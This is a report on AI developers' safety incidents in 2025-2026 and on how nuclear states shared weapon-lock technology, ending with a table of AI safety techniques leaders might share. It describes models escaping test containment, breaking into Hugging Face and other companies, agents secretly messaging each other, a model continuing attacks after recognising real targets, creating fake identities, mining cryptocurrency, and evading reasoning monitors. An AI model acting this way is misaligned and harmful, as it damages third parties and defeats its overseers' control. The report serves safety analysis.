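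Open release is common among followers, perhaps because giving a model away is a good way to win users from a better-known rival. It isn't limited to followers, since OpenAI has released an open-weight model, gpt-oss, and Meta released open-weight models for years. But a developer takes a smaller risk by releasing a model well behind the frontier than by releasing its best one. The gap between open and closed models is also shrinking. UK AISI estimates that open-weight models trail the best closed ones in cyber capability by four to seven months, compared with a previous estimate of six to ten.

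When Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August 2026, it took some of the same precautions as Anthropic, a leading developer, but did not go as far. Anthropic had announced Claude Mythos Preview in April but gave only trusted defenders access because of what the model could do in cyberattacks. Those defenders used the head start to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software, according to Fasano and colleagues. Z.ai likewise warned that its model was very good at finding and exploiting security flaws, and it held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reported that Z.ai also kept the most sensitive features for vetted security partners and published a list of 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 open-source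 projects. A researcher at Concordia AI said Z.ai was the first Chinese laboratory he knew of to justify such a delay on safety grounds.

I think Z.ai deserves some credit for this. But a developer can restrict features to vetted partners only while it keeps the weights private, and Z.ai then published them. Two weeks is also a short time to fix thousands of vulnerabilities and get the repairs to users. The following month, Anthropic's researchers got past the model's safeguards with simple methods.

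Open weights also have advantages. Defenders can use GLM-5.3 to find flaws in their own systems, as Fasano and colleagues acknowledge, without waiting for an American company to approve them. Outsiders can also inspect an open model more freely. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and tested it on its own servers, but to measure the full abilities of the American models, it needed versions with some safeguards switched off. Governments can therefore check a follower's open model even if the developer doesn't cooperate.

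Developers who release a model's weights can't easily find out who is using it. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that Chinese open-weight models are already widely used across the American economy, and that much of this use is hard to track. The committee wants America to build its own alternative, so it has a reason to stress the danger. Still, if someone discovered a serious flaw in one of these models, its developer could publish a corrected version but would have no list of the people who needed it.

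## Which AI developers have had the serious accidents so far?

The leading AI developers have had the most alarming accidents. In 2026, models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google broke into other organisations' computers during tests, as did a model from Meta, which is slightly behind them. Most of the followers' known accidents were more familiar failures, such as an unprotected database or a chatbot that insulted people. But one of these accidents, at xAI, probably harmed more people than all the leaders' break-ins combined.

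### OpenAI and Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several models could carry out cyberattacks. It meant to keep them off the internet, but they got online and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The models ran their own code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of one and obtained some private data. Fortune (2026) reports that they also hacked four other services, which OpenAI didn't name.

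The models were looking for answers to their test. Many already had the right answers but had misread how the test was graded, so the attack did not improve their scores.

OpenAI had almost two months to stop this. On 12 May one AI agent left a note for others in a shared internal service, although OpenAI had set the agents up to work separately. In late May an OpenAI team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet. When the agents' activity crashed the service in early July, the leaders who handled the outage didn't know what those messages meant. They had the service rebuilt and the tests resumed. Hugging Face announced a break-in on 16 July, three days before an internal alarm led OpenAI to investigate.

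Perrow's theory only partly fits this accident. The agents interacted in ways nobody had planned, but the system wasn't tightly coupled, because people had weeks to step in. Sagan's account fits better, because one part of the organisation had a warning that another part needed. Axios likewise concluded in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) that the company had missed several signs and failed to act on them. Inexperience is a poor explanation, because OpenAI has trained large models for longer than almost anyone.

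### Tests that reached real companies

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported three incidents, and Anthropic later found a fourth from January 2026. In each test, a Claude model had to break into a practice machine and find hidden text. The instructions said there was no internet access, but Irregular, the outside firm that built the tests, had left a connection open after a misunderstanding with Anthropic.

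Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target, and reached a database holding several hundred rows of real data. In all four runs it recognised in its written reasoning that the company was real, but carried on. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious program in PyPI, the public library most people install Python software from. Fifteen systems ran the program within about an hour, and the model used login details from one of them to get into a security company's systems. An unreleased research model broke into a third company, but stopped once it realised that the target was real. In the January case, an early version of Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it failed to abort its task.

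Anthropic at first described these cases as closer to operational failures than to alignment failures. It withdrew that explanation in September, because closer study showed that the models had tended to explain away evidence that they were on the real internet. When researchers reran parts of the Mythos 5 case with clearer signs that the targets were real, the model kept attacking until the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic deserves credit for correcting itself, but its first account was more flattering than the corrected one. Other developers' first accounts may also be flattering, and few of those developers have published a revised account.

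The UK AI Security Institute reported another incident with Mythos 5 on 4 August. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the institute had deliberately given the model internet access, and the model then took a series of unauthorised actions, including creating fake online identities to press people into accepting malicious changes to an open-source project.

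Google's Gemini models broke into three companies' systems in May, also during a test run by Irregular. The models reportedly took no information (Kerns, 2026, *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*). Google confirmed the break-ins only in September, after the *Wall Street Journal* reported them. Meta disclosed in August that a model it was developing had hacked an outside system, and it too blamed a testing company's faulty set-up.

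The contractor Irregular built the tests in all four of Anthropic's cases and in Google's, so the cases are weak evidence that the two developers were independently careless. They are better evidence that both relied on the same contractor without checking its work closely enough.

### The followers' accidents

DeepSeek's best-known accident came to light in January 2025, just after its R1 model had made it famous, when researchers at the security company Wiz found one of its databases open to anyone on the internet. The database held more than a million log entries, including users' chats and secret access keys. DeepSeek closed it soon after Wiz got in touch. This looks like the mistake of an inexperienced company that had grown too fast, and OpenAI had made a similar one at a similar stage. In March 2023, four months after ChatGPT's launch, a bug exposed some users' chat titles and payment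 details.

xAI has had several failures with its chatbot, Grok. In May 2025 Grok began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the chatbot's instructions and promised stricter reviews and round-the-clock monitoring. Less than two months later, Grok praised Hitler in public posts, and xAI said the faulty instructions had been active for 16 hours.

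The worst case began in late December 2025, when people used xAI's chatbot, Grok, to undress women and children in photographs. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok, and xAI restricted its image editing in stages. xAI had chosen to be more permissive about sexual content than its rivals, so this was partly a business decision rather than an accident. But its own rules banned sexual images of children, so those images were a clear safety failure.

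A case at Alibaba looks more like OpenAI's. In a December 2025 paper, researchers linked to the company described an agent called ROME, which opened an unauthorised connection to an outside computer during training and diverted computing power to mine cryptocurrency, without being asked to do either. Alibaba's firewall flagged the activity. ROME was a small model, well behind the frontier, so a model doesn't have to be among the most capable to get out of its test environment. The paper also shows that followers disclose at least some of their accidents.

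The table lists these cases by date and adds a product failure at OpenAI in April 2025. A dash means the point is unclear from public accounts.

| Developer and date | Position at the time | Harm | Who detected it | Disclosed voluntarily? | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, January 2025 | Close follower | Users' chats and access keys exposed | Wiz, an outside firm | No, Wiz announced it | Closed the database |
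| OpenAI, April 2025 | Leader | ChatGPT flattered users and endorsed bad decisions | Users | Explained after complaints | Withdrew the update within days |
| xAI, May 2025 | Close follower | Political claims in unrelated answers | Users | Explained after complaints | Promised reviews and monitoring |
| xAI, July 2025 | Close to the front | Antisemitic posts | Users | Explained after complaints | Removed the instructions |
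| Alibaba, 2025 | Follower | Computing power misused | Alibaba's firewall | Yes, in a paper | Added safety training |
| xAI, December 2025 to January 2026 | Follower | Millions of sexualised images | Users and campaigners | No | Restricted image editing |
| Anthropic, from January 2026 | Leader | Outside systems entered and data taken | Anthropic, in a later review | Yes | Better monitoring and rules for testing firms |
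| Google, May 2026 | Leader | Three companies' systems entered | — | No, confirmed after a press report | — |
| OpenAI, July 2026 | Leader | Hugging Face and other services entered | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | Yes, after Hugging Face announced a break-in | Paused some training, added isolation and monitoring |
| Meta, summer 2026 | Close follower | One outside system entered | — | Yes | — |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | Leader | None known | OpenAI's monitoring | Yes | Took frontier training offline |

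Neither Z.ai nor Mistral has had a well-known accident of this kind. The ranking of the others depends on what "serious" means. Grok's images hurt far more people than the break-ins did, but the break-ins matter more as a warning, because the models did things that no user or employee had asked for.

### Why the leaders' list may be longer

Leading developers run more tests, so they have more chances of an accident during testing. Anthropic initially found three incidents in its 141,006 runs, or one per 47,000. If another developer had run 5,000 similar tests with the same faulty set-up, it would have had about a 90% chance of no incident. A developer that never tests its models for hacking skills can't have this kind of accident, but that doesn't make it more careful. Similarly, the small arsenals of newer nuclear states make their accident records look good.

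Somebody also has to notice an accident before it can be reported. Anthropic could at first reach only two of the victims, and neither had detected the intrusion. Anthropic itself learned of it only by searching old records, and even that search missed the January case. The company then widened the search to about 481 million records and had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access. Few followers could afford a search on that scale, although most have far fewer records to search.

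Finally, the developer has to disclose the accident. Suppose a leader has five accidents and publishes four, while a follower has ten and publishes one. The leader would look four times as accident-prone, though it had half as many accidents. But leaders don't always disclose either. In August 2026, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* referred to a string of incidents "reported by every major AI lab", before Google had disclosed its own. A month later, *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) noted that Google had been one of the few labs that hadn't disclosed a lapse.

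A developer may even gain from publicity about an accident, because a model that can hack three companies sounds impressive. Constellation Research asks in *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies* whether the disclosure was partly marketing, and one of its analysts joked that Anthropic was boasting of beating OpenAI by three victims to one. That seems too cynical, since the disclosure could bring lawsuits and regulation. Still, a company that sells the most capable models has more incentive to publicize such an accident than one that sells cheap models.

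### The danger of being in front

The leaders' accidents may also reflect a real danger of building the most capable models. The agents that attacked Hugging Face found security flaws that nobody had known about, which a much weaker model couldn't have done. In September 2026 OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced the first model to reach "Critical", the company's highest level of cyber capability. Such a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. If it escapes from a test, it can do more damage than a follower's model could, even if the developers are equally careful.

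On this view, leading is itself risky because the leader meets each new danger first, as the United States did with its early nuclear bombs.

But the Claude cases required less skill. The models used basic methods, such as guessing weak passwords, and continued for 10 to 34 hours. Some followers' models can probably do this already, including Z.ai's GLM-5.2, which roughly matches Opus 4.6 at cyber tasks. If GLM-5.2 broke into real systems during somebody's badly built test, Z.ai might never hear of it, because the model's weights are public.

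More capable models don't always behave worse. When Anthropic recreated the Mythos 5 case in a simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time. That rate is still high, and a model may behave differently in a simulation, but the improvement suggests that training can offset some of the danger that comes with greater capability.

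So the leaders' accidents partly predict what followers will face a few months later. OpenAI expects many other models, including open-source ones, to reach comparable capabilities soon. Unless followers use those months to prepare, they will be no safer than the leaders were.

### What OpenAI changed

After the July break-in, OpenAI stopped one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks and put its largest planned run on hold. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) also describes a new system that monitors models' actions and written reasoning during training and tests. Staff must pause the work if they can't rule out a serious breach within 30 minutes of an urgent alert. The monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of running the models it watches.

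On 20 September, an OpenAI research model in training gained limited access to the internet and sent a question to a public chatbot. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, a person began to look at it three minutes later, and OpenAI stopped the run after two and a half hours. In May and July, the company had taken almost eight weeks between the first unauthorised internet access and a full investigation.

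The containment had still failed again, and according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment*, the kill switch didn't work either. OpenAI had written a safety case, a structured argument that the training was safe enough to run. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes the company admitting that this argument had assumed the model couldn't reach the live internet.

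OpenAI paused the training and testing of its most capable models until 1 October. It permanently abandoned the affected run and planned a new one with more alignment training, according to *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), a report in the Beijing business newspaper 北京商报. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that the company announced the pause hours after disclosing other incidents from the summer. OpenAI agents searching American government websites had gone beyond their instructions, for instance by reposting public information elsewhere, but don't appear to have revealed anything secret.

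Frontier training at OpenAI now runs without live internet access. If monitors detect that a model has got online anyway, a central system halts the work automatically, and it can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. Detection is therefore likely to be the slowest step, and in September it took up to 15 minutes. OpenAI also uses teams of its strongest models to attack the new barriers, and *Securing our frontier model training environment* reports that they found new ways out. It is much better for OpenAI to find these than for Hugging Face to find them, but the fact that they exist suggests that the barriers aren't yet secure.

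OpenAI now thinks developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing the kind of frontier training run it paused. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because new AI models are harder to predict than aircraft or reactors. The September failure illustrates the difficulty, since even a well-written argument doesn't help if one of its assumptions is false.

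OpenAI has also shelved a model on safety grounds. Reuters reported on 28 September 2026 that the company had dropped GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. According to the *Wall Street Journal*, the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks it was allowed to do. This is better evidence of learning than a new policy, because OpenAI gave up a launch while Anthropic was competing for the same customers. OpenAI lost little by doing so, though, because it released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

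### Do other developers learn from accidents?

Anthropic began its review two days after OpenAI disclosed its accident, found the first three incidents the next day and published them within a week. It also paused training of unreleased models for several weeks, according to Nolan's *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026). It moved about 150 engineers to security and reliability, and set rules for outside firms that test its models without the usual safeguards. Most of the paused work had resumed by early September, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026).

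Anthropic tested its new monitors on the old incidents. The monitors that check a model's written reasoning afterwards missed the Mythos 5 case because, based on that reasoning, they treated the targets as simulated. Other monitors, which can block an action as it happens, reliably caught this behaviour.

Both companies also let outsiders investigate. Redwood Research and METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, published their own report on the OpenAI incident. Anthropic gave METR access to its records and staff. These investigations resemble the visits nuclear operators make to each other's plants, except that the public can read the report on OpenAI.

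The followers show less sign of learning. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT sharing feature after users' conversations turned up in Google searches. A few weeks later, *Forbes* reported that more than 370,000 Grok conversations had become searchable in much the same way. OpenAI's problem had already been in the news, so xAI could have avoided repeating it. xAI also didn't learn enough from its own failure in May 2025 to prevent the one in July.

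Z.ai did better by delaying GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks, but it was following Anthropic's cautious example, not reacting to an accident. Z.ai, DeepSeek, Alibaba, Mistral and xAI are not publicly known to have searched their old test records as Anthropic did, though they may have done so privately. They have also had little time to copy OpenAI's newest measures, which OpenAI described only in October and November 2026.

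## When did nuclear states share safety technology with rivals?

Trailing AI developers might become safer sooner if the leaders gave them safety technology, instead of leaving them to learn from other people's accidents. Nuclear states have had to decide whether to share safety technology with rivals for more than sixty years. Every country gains if its rivals' warheads are safe, because an unauthorised nuclear launch anywhere could start a war or break the norm against using nuclear weapons. Yet the record of sharing is puzzling. The United States explained its first coded locks to the Soviet Union at the height of the Cold War. It later refused to share locks with China and Pakistan, which threatened it far less, but worked with Russia on warhead safety for more than a decade.

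In *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), Jeffrey Ding argues that a state may want to help a rival and still be unable to share a safety device. Whether it can depends on how complex the device is and how well the two countries' engineers already know each other.

### Reasons to refuse

A government that helps a new nuclear state with safety may seem to reward it for building the bomb. Other countries might then expect the same treatment, and the recipient might take the help as a sign that its arsenal is now acceptable.

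Safety devices can also make a state more willing to keep its weapons ready to fire. In a hypothetical example, a warhead stored in pieces has a 1 in 1,000,000 chance each year of going off without orders. A complete warhead on a missile has a 1 in 10,000 chance, and a good lock removes 90% of that risk. If the state trusts the lock enough to start mounting its warheads, the risk for each one rises from 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 100,000, a tenfold increase. If the state was going to mount its warheads anyway, the lock cuts the risk from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000. So the value of sharing the lock depends on what the state would have done without it, which the country sharing it can only guess.

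Politicians who share safety technology with a rival also have to defend the decision at home, where opponents can accuse them of helping an enemy to arm. If the help prevents an accident, they have little to show for it. And some of the technology is secret for good reason, because an engineer who explains how an American warhead resists an accidental explosion may reveal how the warhead works.

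### From padlocks to twelve digits

The earliest permissive action links (PALs) were little more than combination locks. As PALs improved, the risk that sharing them would give away secrets grew.

| Type of PAL | Code | What it added |
|---|---|---|
| Early mechanical locks | A few digits | Physically blocked access to part of the weapon |
| Categories A and B | Four digits | An electrical switch inside the weapon, which B let crews operate from an aircraft |
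| Category C | Six digits | Locks up after a few wrong guesses |
| Category D | Six digits | Accepts several codes, so leaders can release some weapons and not others |
| Category F | Twelve digits | Can also disable the weapon |

A four-digit code has only 10,000 combinations, so a thief who tried one every 30 seconds would get through them all in three and a half days. A six-digit lock that allows five guesses gives the thief a 1 in 200,000 chance of opening it.

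A thief might also ignore the code and rewire the weapon, so designers buried later PALs deep inside the warhead and tied them into its other electrical parts. This made the locks much harder to bypass, but also much harder to share with other states. An engineer can explain a simple switch without knowing anything about the recipient's bomb, but fitting a modern PAL requires detailed knowledge of the warhead around it. Similarly, designers of an environmental sensing device (ESD), which lets a warhead arm only after sensing the motion of a real flight, need to know how hard the missile accelerates and for how long.

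Ding's theory follows from this difference. A state with a simple device can share the idea and let its rival build its own. Sharing a complex device requires passing on tacit knowledge, so engineers from both countries have to work together for a long time, close to each other's secrets. They will do that only if they trust each other to stay within agreed limits, and that trust takes years of earlier contact to build.

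| | Few ties between engineers | Strong ties between engineers |
|---|---|---|
| **Simple device** | Shared: Soviet Union, 1961–63 | Easiest to share, but none of the four cases is of this kind |
| **Complex device** | Not shared: China, 1990–99, and Pakistan, 1998–2003 | Shared: Russia, 1994–2007 |

### A speech for Moscow

American officials told the Soviet Union about PALs mostly by discussing them in public. In December 1962, two months after the Cuban missile crisis, John McNaughton, the Defense Department's top lawyer, described the locks in a speech at an arms control symposium in Michigan. American experts also raised the subject in meetings with Soviet experts.

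The Americans had to reveal very little in the speech, because the idea of a coded lock is simple and a competent Soviet engineer could work out the design from it. The speech also reassured Moscow that an American officer in Germany could not easily start a war alone, so the United States had a reason to give it even if the Soviets never copied the lock.

The Soviet Union later fitted its own locks, but it's hard to know how much the speech influenced that decision. Soviet leaders had always watched their officers closely and would probably have wanted locks anyway.

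### Twenty questions with France

In the 1970s, the United States shared more sensitive knowledge with France through what officials called "negative guidance". American law restricted what officials could reveal about nuclear weapon design, even to an ally, so the French described what they were thinking of doing and the Americans indicated when the French were on the wrong track. History News Network, summarising documents published by the National Security Archive, reports that this help began in 1970–71, earlier than historians had thought. Tertrais, in *New Revelations in US-French Nuclear Cooperation*, also dates the turning point to 1970, when President Nixon decided to help France.

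Negative guidance fits the wording of a secrecy law much better than its purpose, because twenty truthful yes-or-no answers are enough, in principle, to pick one design out of about a million (2<sup>20</sup>). But the method works only for people who already know enough to ask good questions. France had been testing bombs for ten years by then, whereas a beginner would have wasted most of the questions.

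Safety was part of the French programme from early on. In *Guidance on Nuclear Weapons Safety Talks with French*, the State Department official Handyside (1972) advised a colleague on what to tell a British diplomat about the American help. A White House paper from about 1973, available online from the Wilson Center, records an agreement to give the French negative guidance on the trigger of their warhead. Kissinger's *Memorandum From the President’s Assistant for National Security Affairs*, written under President Ford, proposed a single directive to cover both nuclear safety and underground testing.

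People who worry that safety talks are a cover for weapons help could cite this programme, but France was a special case because Washington wanted its nuclear force to become more effective. The same leak to a rival would have been a failure.

### China's unanswered requests

China had asked for PALs well before 1990, when Ding's Chinese case starts. Harold Agnew, who had found a single American soldier guarding nuclear bombs at a NATO base in 1960, later ran the Los Alamos weapons laboratory. In 1982, by then a private citizen, he visited China's nuclear test site at Lop Nur and brought home a request for help with PALs. According to Siegfried Hecker, who ran Los Alamos from 1986 to 1997, Department of Energy officials refused, saying the Non-Proliferation Treaty didn't allow it (*A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*, 2026).

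The legal argument against sharing weapon locks with China looks weak. The Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids nuclear states from helping non-nuclear states acquire nuclear weapons, but a lock isn't a weapon, and the treaty counts China as a nuclear state because it tested a weapon in 1964, before the 1967 cutoff. The argument is stronger for Pakistan and India, which first tested after the cutoff.

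China needed help with weapons safety. In 1994 Hecker and his colleagues concluded that Chinese designers had put reliability first and relied on careful handling for safety. Chinese warheads apparently lacked one-point safety, a design feature that prevents a significant nuclear explosion if the conventional explosive accidentally goes off at any single point. They also seemed to lack newer explosives that are hard to set off by accident. Chinese scientists said they were particularly interested in working on weapons safety, and Hecker recommended such work to Washington.

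The State Department instead limited the programme to preventing proliferation and guarding nuclear material. Six government bodies oversaw it, and most of Washington worried about Chinese spying and possible links to Pakistan's and North Korea's weapons programmes. Scientists from the two countries held five major workshops in two years. In June 1998 they demonstrated a complete system for protecting nuclear material at a civilian institute in Beijing. Hecker hoped that such work would build enough trust to move on to warheads.

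In January 1999, a congressional committee under Christopher Cox completed an initially classified report concluding that China had stolen design information on America's most advanced warheads. The press concentrated on alleged spying at Los Alamos. A separate panel of experts under Admiral David Jeremiah agreed that China had obtained secrets by espionage, but warned against abandoning scientific contacts, which might be valuable for safety and for command and control. Cooperation between the two countries' weapons laboratories stopped anyway, and China cut off contact with the American laboratories for several years.

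Both governments later tried to restart the cooperation. A Chinese general, Qian Shaojun, insisted on a letter saying that the earlier cooperation had been legal and had benefited both sides. The official in charge of the American weapons laboratories could get agreement on "legal" but not on "mutually beneficial", so he never sent the letter. Civilian cooperation recovered for a time, and in 2016 the two countries opened a joint nuclear security centre near Beijing. According to NTI (2026), a non-profit that works to reduce nuclear dangers, strategic competition has since derailed official engagement, although experts from both countries met at the centre in July 2026.

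Hecker, who helped to create the programme, thinks it should have continued, but one of his own stories shows why others were suspicious. In October 1994 his Chinese hosts told him that they needed a few more nuclear tests to make their weapons safer. That same week, without his knowledge, they carried out a test. According to a later history, its main purpose was to demonstrate the principles of more advanced warheads, which would eventually let China put several on one missile. The hosts were telling the truth about safety, since a test in July 1996 did demonstrate the safer explosives, but they also had other plans for the same series of tests.

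### Russia and the warhead exchange

American and Russian engineers went much further in sharing safety technology. *A Roundtable Discussion on the Warhead Safety and Security Exchange Agreement*, introduced by Hecker (2023), includes their accounts of how it happened.

In November 1991, a month before the Soviet Union dissolved, a Soviet delegation came to Washington. Its leader, Viktor Mikhailov, mostly wanted emergency equipment and containers for storing plutonium. Congress was then passing the Nunn-Lugar programme, which paid to secure and dismantle Soviet weapons. Engineers from Sandia, the American laboratory that specialises in the non-nuclear parts of warheads, began designing a container that could survive fires and crashes to hold the plutonium cores.

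Designing even a container involves secrets, because the designers have to know how big the cores are and how much heat they give off. The two sides settled these questions. Rady Ilkaev, a leading Russian weapons scientist, recalls that the first task was to find subjects useful to Russia that didn't involve sensitive research. He says that after the Chernobyl disaster, most Russian weapons specialists concluded that good procedures weren't enough and that technology had to reduce the effect of human error. They knew the Americans were ahead in this.

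In December 1992, on the sidelines of a meeting about storage, the Russians asked to talk about dismantling warheads. Los Alamos passed the proposal to Washington but got no reply. Sandia then set up its own $1 million fund and got permission for joint seminars. In July 1993 a small American team visited an institute in Ekaterinburg, where about thirty Russian specialists greeted them as "Colleagues!" By the end of September, several hundred Russian specialists had taken part, and the laboratories had 40 projects under way on subjects such as explosives and safe transport. The projects were worth $500,000 in all, an average of $12,500 each, and mostly gave the two sides a reason to meet.

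The United States and Russia signed the Warhead Safety and Security Exchange agreement in December 1994, after much of their joint work had begun. One long-running project developed ways to monitor stored warhead containers so that guards could detect tampering. Engineers were still revising the contract for the fifth monitoring experiment in November 2006.

The order of events supports Ding. Engineers first worked together on a simple problem, a strong box, and moved on to more sensitive ones as they got to know each other. Hecker's Russian contributors also stress that both sides had to gain. Lev Ryabev, a senior official in the Russian nuclear ministry, says there would have been suspicion if only one side had benefited.

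### Pakistan's fear of a kill switch

After Pakistan's tests in 1998, some American experts wanted to help it with warhead safety, and the attacks of 11 September 2001 made the idea more urgent. *Managing the Danger from Pakistan's Nuclear Stockpile* estimates that the United States has since provided about $100 million in training and equipment, roughly 1% of American aid to Pakistan over that period. The Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, gives a similar figure for 2001 to 2007 and describes the programme as an attempt to repeat the success of Nunn-Lugar.

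The package contained no PALs or ESDs. It helped Pakistan guard its weapons from outsiders, but did little to stop a weapon from working once someone had it. American law and Pakistan's own reluctance were both obstacles to sharing PALs and ESDs.

The *New York Times* reported in 2007 that Pakistani officials feared American technology might contain a secret "kill switch" that would let Washington turn off their weapons. The fear was reasonable because a permissive action link (PAL) is already designed to stop a weapon from working, so a hidden kill switch would be a small addition. Pakistan could have taken an American lock apart to look for one, but anyone who hid a switch would have expected that. For a country that relies on its bomb to stop an Indian invasion, even a small chance of sabotage might be worse than having no lock.

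Pakistan also had reason to keep American experts away from the weapons themselves, because knowing where the warheads are and how they work is useful both for protecting them and for planning a raid to seize them.

A recipient can avoid the kill switch by building its own lock from an explanation of how one works, as the Soviet Union could in the 1960s. This is easiest with simple devices. With complex ones, the recipient needs more help and has to trust the helper more, so Ding's argument about ties applies to both sides. Pakistan has twelve-digit coded locks today even though the American package included none. China may also have got help elsewhere, since Hecker and his colleagues guessed in 1994 that Russia had helped it with PALs. Refusing to share a safety device doesn't always stop a rival from getting one, but the rival may get it later and the refuser may know less about it.

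### Problems with the theory

Four cases are little evidence for Ding's theory. If the United States had chosen at random which two of the four to help, it would have had a one-in-six chance of picking the two the theory predicts. Ding also knew how all four had turned out before he explained them.

Both successes also involved Moscow. A simpler theory is that the United States helped the one rival that could destroy it, and took more risks with the others because their accidents were less likely to kill Americans. This theory fits all four cases as well as Ding's does. Telling the two apart would require a case where a much weaker rival had close ties with American engineers, or where Moscow wanted a complex device when the two countries' engineers didn't know each other.

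Chinese physicists had worked at the Los Alamos accelerator since the early 1980s, and in 1990 American weapons scientists toured Lop Nur and several other Chinese weapons sites, with access that Hecker calls extraordinary. When Sandia's project leader first dealt with the Russians in late 1991, American scientists had arguably seen more of their Chinese counterparts than of their Russian ones. Yet within two years the Russians had 40 joint projects, while the Chinese were still waiting for permission to start. Ding could reply that visits and lectures are no substitute for solving a problem together, which Russian and American scientists had already done in 1988, when they measured each other's nuclear tests. But Hecker blames Washington for the difference, arguing that the government's control of the programme weakened existing ties between the scientists.

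This suggests that ties between experts may be partly a result of political trust. The governments that let their engineers meet a rival's engineers will be the ones willing to share safety technology. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) concludes from the history of PALs that a record of contact between experts can be critical to later cooperation. That may well be right, but experts will find it hard to build up contact in advance if officials stop it for the same reasons they would refuse to share the technology.

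The collapse of the Soviet Union is the most obvious rival explanation for the Russian case. Washington suddenly feared that warheads would be stolen, and the Russian laboratories were desperate for money. The United States faced no such emergency in China, where Hecker expected similar turmoil in 1994 but didn't find it. Still, the crisis can't explain everything. The exchange with Russia continued into the 2000s, after the worst was over, and Sandia's engineers were building relationships in early 1993 while their government had still not answered the Russians' proposal. The collapse probably made cooperation possible, and the engineers' ties helped determine how far it went.

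It is much less certain whether any of this sharing prevented an accident. No country is known to have had an unauthorised nuclear launch, including Britain, which kept bombs without coded locks (PALs) until 1998. We would therefore expect a state to have a clean record after getting PALs even if they made no difference. The Soviet Union also never published a list of its accidents, so we cannot compare its record before and after 1962.

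The best evidence concerns the security of nuclear material. When Hecker first visited China's main civilian nuclear institute in 1994, he found safety and security practices "lax or non-existent", and he says they changed dramatically over the next thirty years and some 40 visits. Before the 2008 Olympics, American laboratories helped China improve security at 11 facilities that held strong radioactive sources. But China was also becoming much richer and working closely with the IAEA, and would surely have made some of these improvements without American help. Hecker believes the cooperation greatly improved security at all Chinese nuclear sites, but he isn't sure how much China's nuclear weapons program adopted, because the Americans lost contact with it in 1999.

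## Which AI safety techniques could leaders share with rivals?

Jason Matheny, a former White House technology adviser who became head of RAND in 2022, has called for a "Permissive Action Link for AI". The name comes from the coded locks on nuclear weapons that the United States described to the Soviet Union. An AI equivalent would stop people from using a dangerous model without permission. Ideally, a leading developer could explain it to a rival without making the rival's models more powerful. Nobody has built one, and it is harder to build than the warhead locks were.

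A company that runs its AI model on its own servers already has a simple lock, because customers need an account. Controlling who has access is nearly enough for a warhead, but the same AI model can help one customer repair a hospital's network and another break into it, so the company also has to judge what each customer is asking for. Misuse classifiers, separate programs that screen questions and answers, are designed to help with this.

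The lock should also work if somebody steals the model's weights. A developer could encrypt the weights and keep the key in a tamper-resistant chip, so a stolen copy would be useless. This can't protect an open-weight model, because its developer gives everyone a working copy. The lock on an open-weight model would have to be part of the model and survive retraining by people who want to remove it. Developers don't yet have a reliable way to do that.

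A PAL for AI also has to restrain the model as well as people, because a model, unlike a warhead, can act to get around its controls. OpenAI's models got onto the internet during tests although the company meant to keep them off it. No single device is likely to do all of this, so leaders would probably have to share several techniques.

### What each technique would give a rival

Ding's work on nuclear locks suggests asking how much a safety technique reveals and how much hands-on help a rival needs to use it. The table starts with the techniques that are easiest to share.

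| Technique | Gain in safety | Gain in capability | Help needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published frameworks | A list of dangers to test for and a plan for each | Almost none | None |
| Incident reports | Warning of failures that others have had | Little, unless they explain an attack in detail | Little |
| Evaluation methods | Knowledge of what a model can do | A target to train towards | Little for public tests, much for weapons tests |
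| Misuse classifiers | Fewer people get harmful help | Little | Examples of what to block, and regular updates |
| Alignment training | A model that behaves as intended | A more useful model | Details of how the leader trains |
| Monitoring of internal use | Early warning if a model escapes | A view of the leader's research | Access to training systems |
| Security of weights | Fewer thefts | None directly | Frank talk about weak points |

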